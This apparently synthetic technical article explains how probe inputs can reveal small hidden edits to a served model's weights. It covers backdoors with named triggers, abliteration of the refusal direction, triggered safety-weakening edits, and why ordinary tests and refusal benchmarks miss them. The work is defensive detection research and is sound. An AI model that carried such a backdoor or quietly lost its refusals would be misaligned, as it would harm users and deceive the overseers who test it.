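# Synthetic inputs that reveal small hidden changes to a neural network's weights

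## Hidden weight edits and what a tester can see

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which developers set by training and normally leave unchanged afterwards. Someone who later alters the weights, even slightly, can give the network a behaviour that almost no user will come across. It may respond to a secret signal, or comply with harmful requests that it used to refuse, while still giving its usual answers to everyday questions. Here, a *weight edit* means any difference between the original weights and the weights a host is actually running, regardless of who made it or why.

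Many people use networks hosted on somebody else's servers and cannot inspect the weights, so they have to test the network by sending it inputs. A *probe* is an input that a tester sends to find out whether the weights have changed. Ordinary inputs are weak probes for small edits, so researchers have looked for ways to construct inputs whose answers shift when the weights shift. *VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) proposed this for image classifiers, and later work extended it to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots.

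### From weights to an answer

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function. Training repeatedly measures the network's error on examples and adjusts the weights to reduce it.

The last layer produces *logits*, one raw score for every answer the network could give. For an image classifier those answers are labels. For a language model they are tokens, the words and word fragments in its vocabulary; the model picks one token, adds it to the text and runs again for the next. A function called *softmax* turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

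$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the *sampling temperature*, which controls how random the choice of token is. Suppose three tokens have logits 2, 1 and 0. At $T = 1$ their probabilities are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9%. At $T = 0.5$ they are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%, and as $T$ approaches zero the model picks the first token every time.

If an edit lowers the top logit from 2 to 1.9, the top token's probability at $T = 1$ falls to 64.3%. With $T$ near zero, the output doesn't change because the first token is still ahead, though its lead over the runner-up, the *margin*, has shrunk from 1 to 0.9. Much of the difficulty of detecting edits is that the scores can change while the output stays the same.

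How much an edit changes the scores depends on the input. The *gradient* of an output, such as a single logit, with respect to the weights lists how fast that output changes as each weight increases. For a small edit, multiplying each weight's change by its gradient entry and adding up the products gives approximately the change in the output. The gradient differs from input to input, so the same edit can barely change the output on one prompt and change it a lot on another.

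### Kinds of weight edit

Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026) built 270 edited copies of image classifiers to test detection methods in *The Fingerprinting Paradox*. They used six kinds of edit: fine-tuning of the last layer, an attack on chosen inputs, a backdoor, bit flips, quantisation and pruning. For language models, the list must also include edits that weaken refusals. These kinds of edit differ a lot in purpose and in how much they change the weights.

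A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret pattern, the *trigger*. He and colleagues describe a face-recognition network that identifies everybody correctly until someone puts on a particular pair of glasses. It then reports the same chosen identity for any wearer, so that an attacker can get past an access check. A related kind of edit needs no trigger. For example, a network in a self-driving car might misread stop signs but stay accurate on every other sign. Attackers usually install such behaviour by *fine-tuning*, which means continuing the training on extra data.

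Other edits change a small number of weights directly, without a general round of training. These can be benign, as when some developers use them to plant an ownership mark in a model before releasing it.

*Safety weakening* is an edit that makes a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, whether or not that was the aim. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 paper by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues whose title states that fine-tuning an aligned model compromises safety "even when users do not intend to". A company that adapts a chatbot to its own documents may therefore make it refuse less often by accident, so a safety tester has reason to care about edits that nobody meant as attacks.

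The size of the weight change behind a backdoor or a weakened refusal isn't standard, since it depends on the training that produced it. Chauvin and colleagues give figures for fine-tuning in general. They trained copies of a small LLM, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on ordinary chatbot conversations, one conversation per step, and measured the L2 distance from the original (the square root of the sum of the squared changes over all the weights). They compared full fine-tuning with LoRA, a less compute-intensive method that restricts the update to a low-rank matrix, which has far fewer degrees of freedom.

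| Training steps | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 16 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 256 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.5 × 10⁻³ |

After 256 steps, LoRA had moved the model about as far as one step of full fine-tuning. Chauvin and colleagues treat this distance as a proxy for how hard an edit is to detect. They made the fine-tuned copies with a very low learning rate for a benchmark of small changes, so a typical commercial fine-tuning job probably moves the weights further.

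*Quantisation* saves money by storing each weight with fewer digits, and *pruning* does so by setting some of the weights to zero. Either can change a large share of the network's weights, yet the effect on everyday accuracy may be tiny. He and colleagues mention a compressed version of VGG-16, an image classifier, that took up 49 times less storage while its accuracy changed by only 0.33%. A host that secretly serves such a copy keeps the savings while the customer pays for the original model.

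A *bit flip* changes one binary digit of a stored weight, through faulty memory or an attack. Its effect depends almost entirely on which digit flips. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in LLMs, a weight of 0.5 becomes about 0.504 if the last digit flips, but roughly 1.7 × 10³⁸ if the leading digit of the exponent flips. Corrupted weights in general tend to be harmless or ruinous. In one experiment in *TERMon* (2026), a paper on monitoring AI that runs on small devices, 13 of 18 models with corrupted weights kept almost the same accuracy, and the other five lost 73.8 percentage points. Ruinous faults are easy to find with any test, but faults that barely change accuracy, along with backdoors and light fine-tuning, call for special probes.

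### The tester's position

He et al. describe what is now the standard case. An owner trains a model, or downloads one from a trusted source, then keeps a copy and uploads another to a cloud provider, which serves it to the public. The owner's copy is the *reference model*. The served copy may differ from it because an intruder altered the file in transit or in storage, or because the provider swapped in a cheaper model. The owner can send the served copy any input and read the reply, but cannot access its weights.

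A matching hash from the host does not prove that the public is being served the original model. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if any part of the file changes. An owner who had both files could compare their hashes to tell whether the files were identical. Here, though, the host computes the hash, and a dishonest host can compute it from an untouched copy of the original while serving an edited model.

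What the owner can do is run inputs through the reference model, store the answers, and compare them with what the served model returns. An input stored together with the reference model's answer is a *fingerprint*. The comparison can use more or less information, depending on what the host's interface returns:

- *White-box access* means seeing the weights themselves.
- *Grey-box access* means seeing answers together with their probabilities, or at least the probabilities of the top few candidates.
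- *Black-box access* means seeing answers only: a label, or the text that the model wrote.

The owner usually has white-box access to the reference model, and can compute gradients on it to design probes, but has only grey-box or black-box access to the served one. Most served language models don't offer grey-box access. Chauvin and colleagues sent a one-letter prompt to all 813 endpoints (each a particular model at a particular provider) on OpenRouter, a gateway to many LLM services. Of the 710 that replied, 164 (23%) returned log probabilities on request, and only for the top 5 to 20 tokens.

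Log probabilities also vary between identical requests to an unchanged model, because the arithmetic depends on the hardware and on the other requests that the server handles in the same batch. A grey-box tester therefore has to compare averages over repeated requests rather than treat every small discrepancy as an edit. In the three-token example, a grey-box tester can detect the drop in the top probability from 66.5% to 64.3% if the noise is smaller than the drop, but a black-box tester sampling at a temperature near zero cannot.

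Many testers have no reference model. For example, someone who uses a commercial chatbot through its API, the interface by which other programs send it requests, never had the original weights. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) addresses this situation by having the tester record the API's answers on one date and compare them with its answers on a later date. This can reveal that something changed in between, but not whether the model was sound on the first date. A tester without the weights also cannot use their gradients to design probes.

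### Silent changes in 2025

In 2025 two companies published accounts of unintended changes to models they were serving. Neither traced the trouble to a weight edit, so the cases are evidence about how well people notice changes, not about how common weight edits are.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs a chatbot called Grok on the social network X. In February 2025 Grok briefly censored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed an employee who had pushed an unapproved change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places ahead of every user's message. In May it happened again, and Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI's own post on X, which Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) reproduces, dates the unauthorised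 change to about 3:15 in the morning on 14 May. According to Newsday (2025), the company attributed it to an employee and said that it had violated internal policies.

The July incident involved an update to code upstream of Grok, not a rogue employee. The update went live on the night of 7 July, according to Grok team posts quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), and Grok started posting antisemitic remarks. The update was active for 16 hours, KEYT reported. xAI blamed an outdated instruction in the system prompt, not the underlying model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*.

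These episodes are good evidence that a change can get past a company's own controls, but weak evidence that it can stay hidden, because the output was so outrageous that users noticed within about a day in both May and July. xAI has since published Grok's prompts on GitHub. Outsiders can read them but, as with a hash supplied by the host, cannot confirm that the live system uses the published text.

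Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping infrastructure faults. On 5 August 2025, the company began sending about 0.8% of requests for its model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August misrouted more traffic, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. The company deployed a fix for this fault on 4 September. A misconfiguration introduced on 25 August occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and a compiler bug sometimes made the system drop the most probable token.

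Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not tell their reports from the usual complaints. Its checks before and after a release, which include benchmarks, safety evaluations and trial deployments to small groups, missed the problem, in part because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes". Chauvin and colleagues cite the case as one that went undetected for weeks despite affecting 16% of requests at peak. That is accurate, but the routing fault affected under 1% of requests for the first three and a half weeks, and the 16% figure is for a single hour near the end. Even so, Anthropic had full access to its own model and took about a month to find a fault that its users were reporting.

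Outside monitoring suggests that smaller changes are routine. In the log-probability study, Chauvin and colleagues sent the prompt "x" every hour to 189 endpoints from 10 providers for more than four months. They flagged a change only when the shift in log probabilities was at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's usual level, and found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of these changes, 34 were on open-weight models, which customers might expect to stay the same because anyone can download the weights. When the researchers asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Nobody has confirmed what any of the 37 were. Some may have been weight edits and others new software or hardware, which the method cannot tell apart.

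### Adversarial examples, triggers and ownership fingerprints

A probe for weight edits is easy to confuse with an *adversarial example*, an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Both often start from a normal image or sentence and follow gradients to improve it. But an adversarial example exploits how a fixed model's output changes with the input, while a probe is a fixed input that exploits how the output changes with the weights. An adversarial example can be useless as a probe because, if the model prefers the wrong answer by a large margin, a small edit will not change that answer. A probe also doesn't need a correct answer. It can be a meaningless string, as long as the tester knows how the reference model responds to it.

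A trigger activates one particular backdoor. Only the person who planted the backdoor knows the trigger, and a tester has no realistic chance of guessing it. Probes don't need to contain the trigger, because installing a backdoor changes weights that the model also uses to process other inputs. If a probe is sensitive to those weights, the model's answer to it can change without the hidden behaviour being set off. A changed answer shows only that the model is different, whereas finding the trigger would reveal what the backdoor does.

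The closest relative is the *ownership fingerprint*, and the shared word causes real confusion. Here a developer suspects that somebody else's product is a modified copy of the developer's model, and wants a test that still recognises it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, built such a test, LLMPrint. For each of many random pairs of tokens $w^+$ and $w^-$, they search for a prompt on which the original model slightly prefers $w^+$ as its first output token. The search minimises a sum of two losses, the second multiplied by a constant that sets its importance:

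$$L_u = -\log \sigma(z^+ - z^-) + \alpha\,|z^+ - z^-|$$

$$L_r = \max\Big(0,\ \log \sum_{k \ne w^+, w^-} e^{z_k} - z^+\Big)$$

In the first loss, $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the logits of the two tokens. The logarithm favours prompts on which the model prefers $w^+$, and the term with the constant $\alpha$ keeps that preference small, which makes it specific to this model. The second loss penalises prompts on which the rest of the vocabulary together outweighs $w^+$, so that the model is still choosing between the same two tokens after later training.

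A small gap between two top tokens also makes a prompt useful for detecting edits, so tests of a model's origin and tests of its integrity can use similar prompts. LLMPrint, an origin test, checks whether a suspect model keeps enough of the original's preferences overall, against a threshold that Hu and colleagues calibrate on unrelated models, so it tolerates a few reversed preferences. An integrity test should flag even one reversal beyond the noise. Hu and colleagues tried LLMPrint on 463 variants with further training and 230 quantised ones, from five original models. It recognised most of them as descendants with almost no false alarms, and the ones it missed tended to have lost a lot of general ability. A tester who took a match to mean that the weights were intact would therefore have passed most of those 693 altered copies.

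## Why ordinary prompts can miss a backdoor or a weakened refusal

Whether a weight edit shows in a model's answer depends on the gradient for that particular input. Put all the weights of a model in one long list $w$, call the edit $\Delta w$, and write $z(x, w)$ for the logits that the model gives on input $x$. For a small edit, the shift in the logits is roughly

$$z(x, w + \Delta w) - z(x, w) \approx J(x)\,\Delta w$$

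$J(x)$ is the *Jacobian*, a table with one row for every logit and one column for every weight. Each row is the gradient of one logit on this input. VerIDeep (He et al.) uses this approximation. The approximation leaves out terms that grow with the square of the edit's size, so it works well for light fine-tuning but can fail badly for heavy pruning or a flipped exponent bit.

For a single logit with gradient $g(x)$, the right-hand side is a dot product:

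$$\Delta z \approx g(x) \cdot \Delta w = \|g(x)\|\,\|\Delta w\| \cos\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between the gradient and the edit. If the two are perpendicular, $\cos\theta$ is zero and the logit does not change to first order, however large the gradient and the edit are. An edit therefore barely changes the logit on any input whose gradient is nearly perpendicular to it.

Two random directions in a space of $n$ dimensions are typically nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.00002 for a model with 2.8 billion weights. Edits aren't random, though, because fine-tuning on triggered examples moves the weights along the gradients of those examples, so the shift on triggered inputs is large. Attackers usually also penalise changed answers on normal inputs, which pushes the edit towards being perpendicular to the gradients of those inputs.

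### An example in the last layer

The last layer of a language model has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. It computes a token's logit by multiplying each weight in that token's row by the matching *activation*, a number from the layer below, and adding up the products. The gradient of the logit with respect to that row is exactly the list of activations, because nothing non-linear comes between the weights and the logit.

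Suppose an edit adds (0, 0.2) to the weights that multiply two activations in one token's row, and leaves all other weights unchanged. On an ordinary prompt these activations are 3 and 0.1, so the token's logit shifts by 0 × 3 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The shift is much larger on a triggered prompt or a probe, where the second activation is much larger.

| Input | Activations | Shift in the logit | Angle to the edit |
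| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary prompt | (3, 0.1) | 0.02 | 88° |
| Triggered prompt | (1, 10) | 2.0 | 6° |
| Probe | (2, 6) | 1.2 | 18° |

The probe works without containing the trigger or reproducing the activations it causes, because the second activation only has to be large enough for the edit to have an effect. Some edits affect every prompt. If the attacker had instead added 0.2 to the token's bias, a constant that the layer adds for any input, the logit would have risen by 0.2 on every prompt.

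For a weight deeper in the network, the gradient is the activation that enters the weight multiplied by the rate at which the logit responds to the neuron that the weight feeds. If either factor is close to zero, a small change to the weight has little effect on the logit for this input.

### Four causes of silence

The ordinary prompt in the table barely reveals the edit because its activations, though not small overall, lie mostly along a direction that the edit left alone. In a real model, the same thing happens when the neurons that the edit relies on are only weakly active, or when the contributions of many edited weights cancel out. A tester with white-box access could still measure the remaining shift, but one as small as 0.02 is easy to miss.

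Inactive neurons can hide some weight changes completely. Many image classifiers use ReLU, a function that passes positive numbers on and turns negative ones into zero. Using the chain rule, He and colleagues find that when a neuron's output is zero, every weight leading out of it has a gradient of exactly zero, so changing only those weights, by any amount, leaves the model's output the same. They therefore use several probes, chosen to activate as many neurons as possible between them. Weights leading *into* an inactive neuron also have a zero gradient, but a large enough edit to them can push the neuron above zero, which the first-order rule does not predict. Most recent language models use smoother functions whose output for negative inputs is close to zero rather than exactly zero, so their inactive neurons hide changes only partly.

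Even a large shift can leave the answer unchanged if the margin is too wide. Suppose the edited token trails the leading token by 1 on the probe. The shift of 1.2 puts it in front, and a black-box tester sees a different word. If it had trailed by 1.5, the tester would see the same word as before, although the logit moved 60 times as far as on the ordinary prompt. Hoque and colleagues tested probes made by VerIDeep, a method that seeks a large gradient and ignores the margin. When the last layer was fine-tuned, these probes changed their label in only 0.01% of cases, compared with 15% and 21% for two methods that look for images with nearly tied labels. The VerIDeep probes did better under an attack on chosen inputs, changing label in 19% of cases. They almost never revealed the fine-tuning to a tester who saw only labels, probably because their margins were wide.

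A tester can detect shifts smaller than the margin by sampling at a higher temperature, because how often each token appears then reflects its probability. But sampling adds noise. In the earlier example of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, the model picks the second one 24.5% of the time at a temperature of 1. A shift of 0.02 raises that to 24.8%. To have an 80% chance of telling those two rates apart at the usual 5% significance level, the tester needs about 105,000 requests. A shift of 1.2 raises the rate to 51.8%, and about 20 requests are enough. Repetition can in principle reveal any nonzero shift, but an ordinary prompt would need an impractical number of requests.

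### Backdoored models on ordinary tests

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small backdoored language model that answers quiz questions in which the user also suggests an answer, such as asking for the capital of Peru while guessing Quito. Without the trigger, the model gets about 88% of the questions right, the same as before the backdoor was added. When the prompt starts with "Quartz ledger:", it agrees with the user's wrong guess on nearly every test prompt. Someone who tested it only on quiz questions without the trigger would see no sign of the backdoor, however many they asked.

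Attackers can aim for this result directly. Dumford and Scheirer (2018), in *Backdooring Convolutional Neural Networks via Targeted Weight Perturbations*, altered face-recognition networks so that they would accept a chosen impostor as an enrolled user. Their illustration shows a photograph of Leonardo DiCaprio passing as Tom Brady. The impostor's own face acts as the trigger, so no added pattern is needed. Their search discarded any candidate network that lost 1.5 percentage points or more of accuracy on everybody else, so an overall accuracy test is a poor check on a network chosen this way.

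The pattern is similar for language models that can use tools. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) covers backdoors triggered by ordinary words. These backdoors worked on more than 94% of triggered queries in every configuration, while scores on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, fell by less than 1%. Among 5,000 general-purpose queries, 0.8% to 1.2% set off the backdoor by accident when the trigger was a single word, and at most 0.3% did when it was a combination of two or more. At a rate of 1%, a tester needs about 300 ordinary queries for a 95% chance of at least one activation. At 0.1%, the rate for combinations of four and five words, the tester needs about 3,000 and still has to recognise the odd reply.

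Much smaller edits can add a backdoor. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) changed about 5,600 of the 2.78 billion weights in the language model Phi-2, or 0.0002%, so that a trigger made it print a fixed marker. Tanveer then compared the original and edited models on eight ordinary prompts using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero if they match. The mean was 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, and both models gave the same token the highest probability at every position tested. For comparison, Tanveer fine-tuned two copies of an older model, GPT-2, identically except for the random seed. Their divergence was 0.057, almost 3,800 times as much.

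The ratio is only a rough guide because it compares two different models. The sample of eight prompts is also small. Even if they were drawn at random, seeing no change in the top token on any of them would only show, at 95% confidence, that the edit changes it on at most 31% of all prompts. The result is good evidence that a short manual check will miss such an edit, but weaker evidence that a long one would.

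### Where a weakened refusal shows

A tester looking for a backdoor doesn't know the trigger. A general safety weakening is easier to find because it acts on harmful requests, which anyone can write or download from a standard list. It stays hidden only while the tester sends nothing but harmless prompts.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) helps explain why weakening a model's refusal barely changes its responses to harmless prompts. In each of 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion weights, the researchers found one direction in activation space that controls refusal. Removing that direction mostly stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, while adding it made them refuse harmless ones. One model, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that it could be dangerous.

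Removing the refusal direction from a prompt's activations deletes only the part that lies along that direction, so the effect on the prompt depends on how large that part was. Suppose the second activation in the earlier example were the refusal direction. The ordinary prompt would barely change, going from (3, 0.1) to (3, 0), while a prompt at (1, 10) would go to (1, 0). Arditi and colleagues found that in one of the models, Qwen 1.8B Chat, activations on 128 harmful instructions pointed strongly along the direction and activations on 128 harmless ones did so far less.

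The edit accordingly had little effect on harmless behaviour. The KL divergence on harmless instructions was between 0.014 and 0.092 across the 13 models, and scores on general benchmarks fell by less than 1% on average. The effect was a little smaller than it would otherwise have been, because the researchers picked each direction partly for its small effect on other behaviour. The KL divergences are still roughly 900 to 6,000 times Tanveer's figure for the Phi-2 backdoor, so weakening refusal seems to change outputs on harmless prompts much more than the quietest backdoors do, though the two measurements used different models and prompts.

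The edit did show up on one ordinary benchmark, TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions. All 13 models lost between 1.0 and 5.9 points. Arditi and colleagues point out that its questions about conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation come close to topics that models refuse. Harmless prompts close to those topics produce activations with a larger component along the refusal direction, so the edit removes more from them.

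Later work has complicated the claim that a single direction controls refusal. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found whole families of directions that can control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of dangerous requests, of requests that are too vague to answer, and of requests that treat the model as a person. The directions for these were clearly different, but strengthening any one made the model refuse more of everything. When the safety direction was removed, refusals of harmful requests collapsed, but the model still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were vague, unsupported or treated the model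 as a person. A tester who checked only that a model still refuses something could therefore pass a model that had lost its safety refusals.

Newer edits can change a model's behavior on harmless prompts very little, partly because the people who make them screen for this. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, made 42 edited versions of ten older and newer models. The selection rule allowed only edits whose KL divergence from the original model was at most 0.1, measured at the first token of the reply and averaged over 100 harmless prompts. That limit is close to the largest divergence that Arditi and colleagues found. The rule did not limit the loss of capability, so a tester who compares only first tokens on harmless prompts can miss damage that shows up elsewhere.

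The change is usually large on harmful requests. Arditi and colleagues ran their edited models on the 159 requests of HarmBench, a standard refusal test. The share that got a harmful answer rose from 7.0% to 79.2% for Qwen 7B and from 9.5% to 84.3% for Qwen 14B. A careful tester would notice a change that large, but a refusal test can give the wrong result in several ways.

The system prompt can hide a weakened refusal. After the edit, Llama-2 70B gave harmful answers to 62.9% of the HarmBench requests with no system prompt, but to only 4.4% with its default one, which tells it at length to be safe. The unedited model gave harmful answers to 0.0% with the same default prompt. A tester who kept the default would have seen about seven harmful answers out of 159 from a model that had lost most of its refusals. Arditi and colleagues also tried 12 different system prompts on the smaller Llama-2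 7B, and the share of harmful answers averaged 30.0%, with a standard deviation of 23.3 percentage points. The system prompt made hardly any difference to the Qwen models.

The way a test identifies refusals can also distort its results. Many tests count a reply as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase such as "I cannot". Some edited models open with such a phrase and then answer the request anyway, so the count makes them look safer than they are. Others drop the phrases without giving any real help, so they look less safe than they are. Young found that keyword counts agreed with an automatic judge on average but differed from it by about 7 points for a typical model. Refusal also depends heavily on the decoding settings, so Young used the same ones for every model. A tester who compares a served model with a reference model has to do the same, or the settings alone may account for the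 difference.

A partly weakened refusal is even harder to detect. In Young's tests, some newer models kept up to 37 percentage points more of their refusals after the edit than their predecessors did, depending on the method and the model family. Google's newer Gemma release appeared more resistant than the older one because of one set of requests for malicious code, but it was less resistant on the public test sets. So an edit can weaken refusals a lot for one kind of harmful request and only slightly for another. If an edit lowers a model's refusal rate from 95% to 90%, a tester comparing the original and edited models needs about 430 harmful prompts for each to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Many refusal tests contain only 100 or 200.

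Finally, an attacker can tie the weakened refusal to a trigger, which creates the same problem as any other backdoor. *SAFETYEDIT* (Ke, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested such an edit on Llama-3.1-8B with the 100 harmful requests of JailbreakBench. An automatic judge found harmful content in 89% of replies with the trigger and 6% without it, compared with 5% for the unedited model. One extra harmful reply in 100 is well within chance, so an ordinary refusal test would miss this edit. Ordinary capability tests would miss it too, since scores on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, changed by at most 0.3 points across four models.

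### What leaks without the trigger

A backdoor is usually defined as doing nothing until its trigger appears. In the ideal case that He and colleagues describe, the edited model gives a wrong answer only if the input contains the trigger. They conclude that a customer who doesn't know the trigger can't produce an input that distinguishes the edited model from the original. Taken literally, this would rule out their own method, since their probes don't contain the trigger either. The probes work because real edits also change the model's outputs on some inputs without the trigger.

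Ordinary prompts often miss a backdoor or a weakened refusal. Hoque and colleagues made backdoored image classifiers under a rule that accuracy on clean images could drop by no more than 3 percentage points. Even with no trigger present, the edits changed the label on 6.44% of ordinary images. Accuracy can drop by less than the share of changed labels because a label that goes from wrong to right cancels one that goes from right to wrong, and a change from one wrong label to another has no effect. Comparing each answer with the reference model's therefore reveals changes that comparing two accuracy scores does not.

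Small edits can be more noticeable on ordinary inputs than large ones. In *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?*, Garg, Kumar and colleagues (2020) put backdoors into text classifiers while limiting how far any single weight could move. One classifier, which labeled film reviews as positive or negative, was 79.96% accurate before the edit.

| Largest change allowed to any weight | Accuracy without the trigger | Success with the trigger |
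| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 79.60% | 52.05% |
| 0.005 | 72.76% | 72.08% |
| 0.01 | 75.77% | 92.48% |
| 0.1 | 78.87% | 100% |
| No limit | 79.76% | 100% |

At a limit of 0.001, the backdoor barely works, since about half of the answers would match the attacker's choice by chance. At 0.005, it works some of the time and lowers ordinary accuracy by more than 7 points. At looser limits, that loss almost disappears. Garg and colleagues suggest that no set of weights within a tight limit satisfies both aims, so training installs the backdoor at the expense of everything else. On two other datasets, the looser edits raised ordinary accuracy, by up to about 2 points for the same type of classifier, which can also reveal the edit. An edit's size therefore doesn't reliably predict how hard it is to detect.

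The language-model edits that Ke and colleagues compared with their own also vary in how much they change untriggered behavior. JailbreakEdit lowered Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU score by 15.8 points without the trigger, which any ordinary capability test would catch. SteerEdit barely changed the MMLU score but increased harmful answers to untriggered HarmBench requests by 13.1 percentage points, or about 25 of 191 requests, compared with 3.6 points for SAFETYEDIT. Ke and colleagues rebuilt SteerEdit themselves, so its original developers might get fewer side effects. Tanveer's method also had uneven effects. It barely changed Phi-2's outputs, but on the much smaller GPT-2 it produced a KL divergence of 0.926, slightly more than the 0.862 from ordinary fine-tuning.

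Inputs that resemble a trigger can also have some of its effect. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger also set off harmful replies, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. Random sampling still seldom produces such inputs. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), the researchers planted a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter and had the model write 512 texts with no prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth book. It wouldn't have set the backdoor off, but it ranked second of the 512 on their measure of abnormal behaviour. The texts ranked first and third were a string of digits and some arithmetic, so a high score was far from proof that a text resembled the trigger.

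Some leaks have no visible connection with the trigger. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that training a harmful trigger into a model can degrade its general behaviour, so the paper's experiments use a harmless trigger that only switches the output language. Removing refusals can have similar side effects. Young mentions a study in which the edited models made more optimistic decisions on a task that had never drawn a refusal.

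A good probe is an input on which the hidden change has a large effect. In tests by Hoque and colleagues, backdoors that changed 6.44% of the labels on ordinary images changed between 76% and 79% of the labels on images where the model's top two labels were nearly tied. An edit that affects ordinary outputs as little as the one in Phi-2 leaves a probe much less to amplify. For some backdoor constructions, cryptographers have proved that no feasible search will find an input that reveals the backdoor.

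## Inputs that maximise sensitivity to the weights

Most later work on probes builds on the 2018 VerIDeep paper, which describes how to find images that make a network's outputs change as much as possible when its weights change. These images are called Sensitive-Samples, and later papers call the method *sensitive-sample fingerprinting*, or SSF. The peer-reviewed version, He, Zhang and Lee's *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks*, appeared in 2019.

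### A score for an unknown edit

Write $f(W, x)$ for the list of probabilities that a classifier gives to its labels on image $x$, where $W$ stands for the weights under study. If the owner knew the edit $\Delta w$, the best probe $v$ would be the image on which the edit moves the probabilities furthest:

$$v = \arg\max_x \|f(W + \Delta w, x) - f(W, x)\|^2$$

The owner doesn't know $\Delta w$, so nobody can compute this directly. He and colleagues replace the difference with the first-order approximation from the previous section. For each output $f_i$ this gives

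$$\big(f_i(W + \Delta w, x) - f_i(W, x)\big)^2 \approx \Big(\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial W} \cdot \Delta w\Big)^2$$

They then treat the right-hand side as proportional to the squared length of the gradient, which removes the edit from the problem. Adding up over all the outputs gives the *weight sensitivity* of an image:

$$S(x) = \sum_i \Big\|\frac{\partial f_i(W, x)}{\partial W}\Big\|^2 = \Big\|\frac{\partial f(W, x)}{\partial W}\Big\|_F^2$$

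The last expression is the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian, which is the sum of the squares of its entries. The owner can calculate it from the original model alone. The derivation depends on the step that removes the edit, which is valid only as an average over random edits.

$W$ can include every weight, but in the experiments it covers only the weights and biases of the last layer, because every attack known at the time changed that layer and the output is most sensitive to it. The score doesn't account for edits confined to earlier layers, though these may still show up through the activations that reach the last layer.

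For the last layer the score reduces to a product of two factors. If $h$ is the list of activations entering the layer and $p$ the list of probabilities coming out,

$$S(x) = (\|h\|^2 + 1)\,\sum_{i,j} p_i^2\,(\delta_{ij} - p_j)^2$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise, and the extra 1 comes from the biases. The first factor grows with the size of the activations. The second depends on how the probabilities are spread. With two labels it equals $4p^2(1-p)^2$, which is 0.25 when the labels are tied and about 0.0004 when one has 99% of the probability. So although He and colleagues did not set out to find images with small margins, their formula gives such images a large advantage. That advantage exists only because the outputs are probabilities. With logits as outputs, the second factor would be a constant.

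### Climbing from a natural image

The search starts from an ordinary image, such as a photograph of a face. At each step, the program computes how $S$ changes with every pixel and moves the pixels slightly in the direction that raises $S$. Because $S$ is made of gradients, this means differentiating a gradient. The program then sets any pixel value below 0 to 0 and any value above 255 to 255. This clipping is the projection in *projected gradient ascent*, the name of the method.

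The probe should also look like a normal input, so that a dishonest host can't recognise the test. The loop therefore stops once the image has changed too much, relative to the size of the original. It also stops after 1,000 steps. In the 2019 experiments each probe took 3.2 seconds on average.

The distance limit reduces sensitivity. When He and colleagues removed it and let the search run for tens of thousands of steps, the score rose steeply and then levelled off, while the image drifted away from the original and developed visible artefacts. Probes for a one-layer face classifier also came out brighter than the originals, with many pixels at the maximum value. The formula explains this, since the activations in a one-layer network are the pixels themselves, and brighter pixels make the first factor larger.

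On the face-recognition model, adding random noise to ordinary images, rotating them or distorting them also raised the detection rate, but less than SSF did, and the altered images looked less like the originals than SSF's did.

### Choosing a set that covers more neurons

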